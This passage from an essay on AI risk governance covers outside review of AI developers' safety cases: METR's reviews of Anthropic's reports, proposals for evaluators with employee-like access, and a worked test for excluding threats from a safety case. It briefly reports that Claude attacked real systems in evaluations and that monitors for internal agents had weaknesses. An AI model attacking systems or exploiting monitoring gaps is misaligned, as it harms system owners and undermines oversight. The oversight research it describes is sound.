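Omissions are harder for a reviewer to find than bad arguments because they don't appear in the text. METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August report show how much reviewers depend on access. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote one of them, published in October, using only the company's internal report, because they had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced deeper access for evaluators.

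In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), after seeing a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The two reviews dealt with different threats, so access may not be the only reason the second went further.

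A company sometimes finds its own omissions while preparing records for an outside reviewer. Anthropic's first search for evaluations in which Claude had attacked real systems found only three of the four incidents, because the AI agents it relied on missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff noticed the missing set, which contained the fourth incident, while collecting material METR had requested. This was before anyone at METR had read the transcripts.

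Charnock and colleagues, writing for the research organisation GovAI, propose going much further. Independent evaluators would work inside a developer's offices with roughly the access of an employee who does similar risk assessments. They could interview engineers, attend meetings and compare what the company has written with what it does. Employees might also tell them about concerns they hadn't raised with management.

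Charnock and colleagues describe two early attempts:

- In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents, and found weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. METR described one of them as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure, so a reader of a risk report would have had almost no chance of finding it.
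- In July and August, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They saw limitations in the transcripts they had received and asked for a fuller set. They couldn't question the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

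Charnock and colleagues want such assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive information, but not findings just because they were unfavourable. If it refused a request for information, it would have to explain why.

Charnock and colleagues' proposal also has a boundary. It concerns a developer's own use of AI, and its minimum version covers the monitoring of internal agents, the permissions and security controls on those agents, and the alignment of the models. An evaluator who kept strictly to those subjects could have missed Anthropic's contractor platforms, where the danger was misuse by people. They recommend widening the assessments later to find more "unknown unknowns". An easier first step would be to give evaluators a list of every access route and let them choose a few to investigate.

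Developers have reasons to hesitate about working with outside evaluators, who may learn trade secrets, take up engineers' time or find evidence that later appears in a lawsuit. If participation is voluntary, only the companies that take part face these risks. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting, confidentiality agreements and a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor. They also mention contracts that would let a developer withdraw before publication, but these could suppress the reports that outsiders most need.

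In October, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

The public may still see little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore see what evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgment of it.

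### A test for an acceptable exclusion

Since every boundary leaves something out, a developer needs a way to tell a reasonable exclusion from a careless one. The arguments above suggest four conditions:

1. **The exclusion is written down.** Otherwise nobody outside the team can dispute it.
2. **Someone has estimated its risk or put an upper bound on it.** An excluded threat can be larger than all the threats the case covers.
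3. **An owner has accepted it.** The owner must have agreed to take responsibility and must be able to act.
4. **A stated event reopens it.** An exclusion that is reasonable today may stop being reasonable when the model, its users or its tools change.

Suppose a company tolerates a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 that its models contribute to a biological catastrophe. Its safety case covers the public chatbot. It excludes a programme in which 20 vetted biologists use the model without filters, and it also excludes the fine-tuned copies that customers make through the company's service.

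| Condition | Programme for biologists | Customers' fine-tuned copies |
|---|---|---|
| Written down | Yes, with the number of users and their access | Yes: "Customers are responsible for models they fine-tune" |
| Risk estimated or bounded | Yes, at 0.000002 a year | No |
| Accepted by an owner | The head of safety, who can close the accounts | Nobody; customers agreed only to general terms of service |
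| Reopened by a stated event | A 21st user, a model that is better at biology, or six months | None |

To estimate the risk from the 20 biologists, the company assumes that each has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of being a would-be attacker, and that such a person would have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe with the model's help. Together these give an annual risk of at most 0.000002, or 2 per cent of the tolerance. Both assumptions are rough, but even if both probabilities were five times higher, the risk would be only half the tolerance. An outsider who thinks the vetting is poor can use a different number and see whether the conclusion changes.

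The second exclusion fails, although many readers would find its wording normal. Nobody has tested what a customer could do with the service. The customers named as responsible can't see the company's monitoring logs and never agreed to manage a biological threat. If the company raised the upload limit from 1,000 training examples to 100,000, nothing would prompt it to reconsider the exclusion. For the exclusion to pass, the company would have to attack its own service under the current limits, estimate the remaining risk, find an owner for that risk, and reopen the exclusion whenever the limits changed.

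Passing the test doesn't make an exclusion safe, because the estimate could be badly wrong. Small exclusions can also add up. Fifty programmes like the one for biologists would use up the whole tolerance, so the company needs to keep a running total. The test can't be applied to a threat nobody has thought of, so the company also needs a wide search and people outside the team to question it.

The third condition also has a weakness. An executive who wants to launch a product may be too willing to accept its risks, and most of the people who would suffer in a catastrophe have no say. Charnock and colleagues recommend taking serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body. The invented company could let its head of safety accept exclusions of up to 5 per cent of the tolerance, and require board approval and published reasons for anything larger. The head of safety could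 then approve the biologists' programme, but if it grew beyond 50 people, the board would have to decide.
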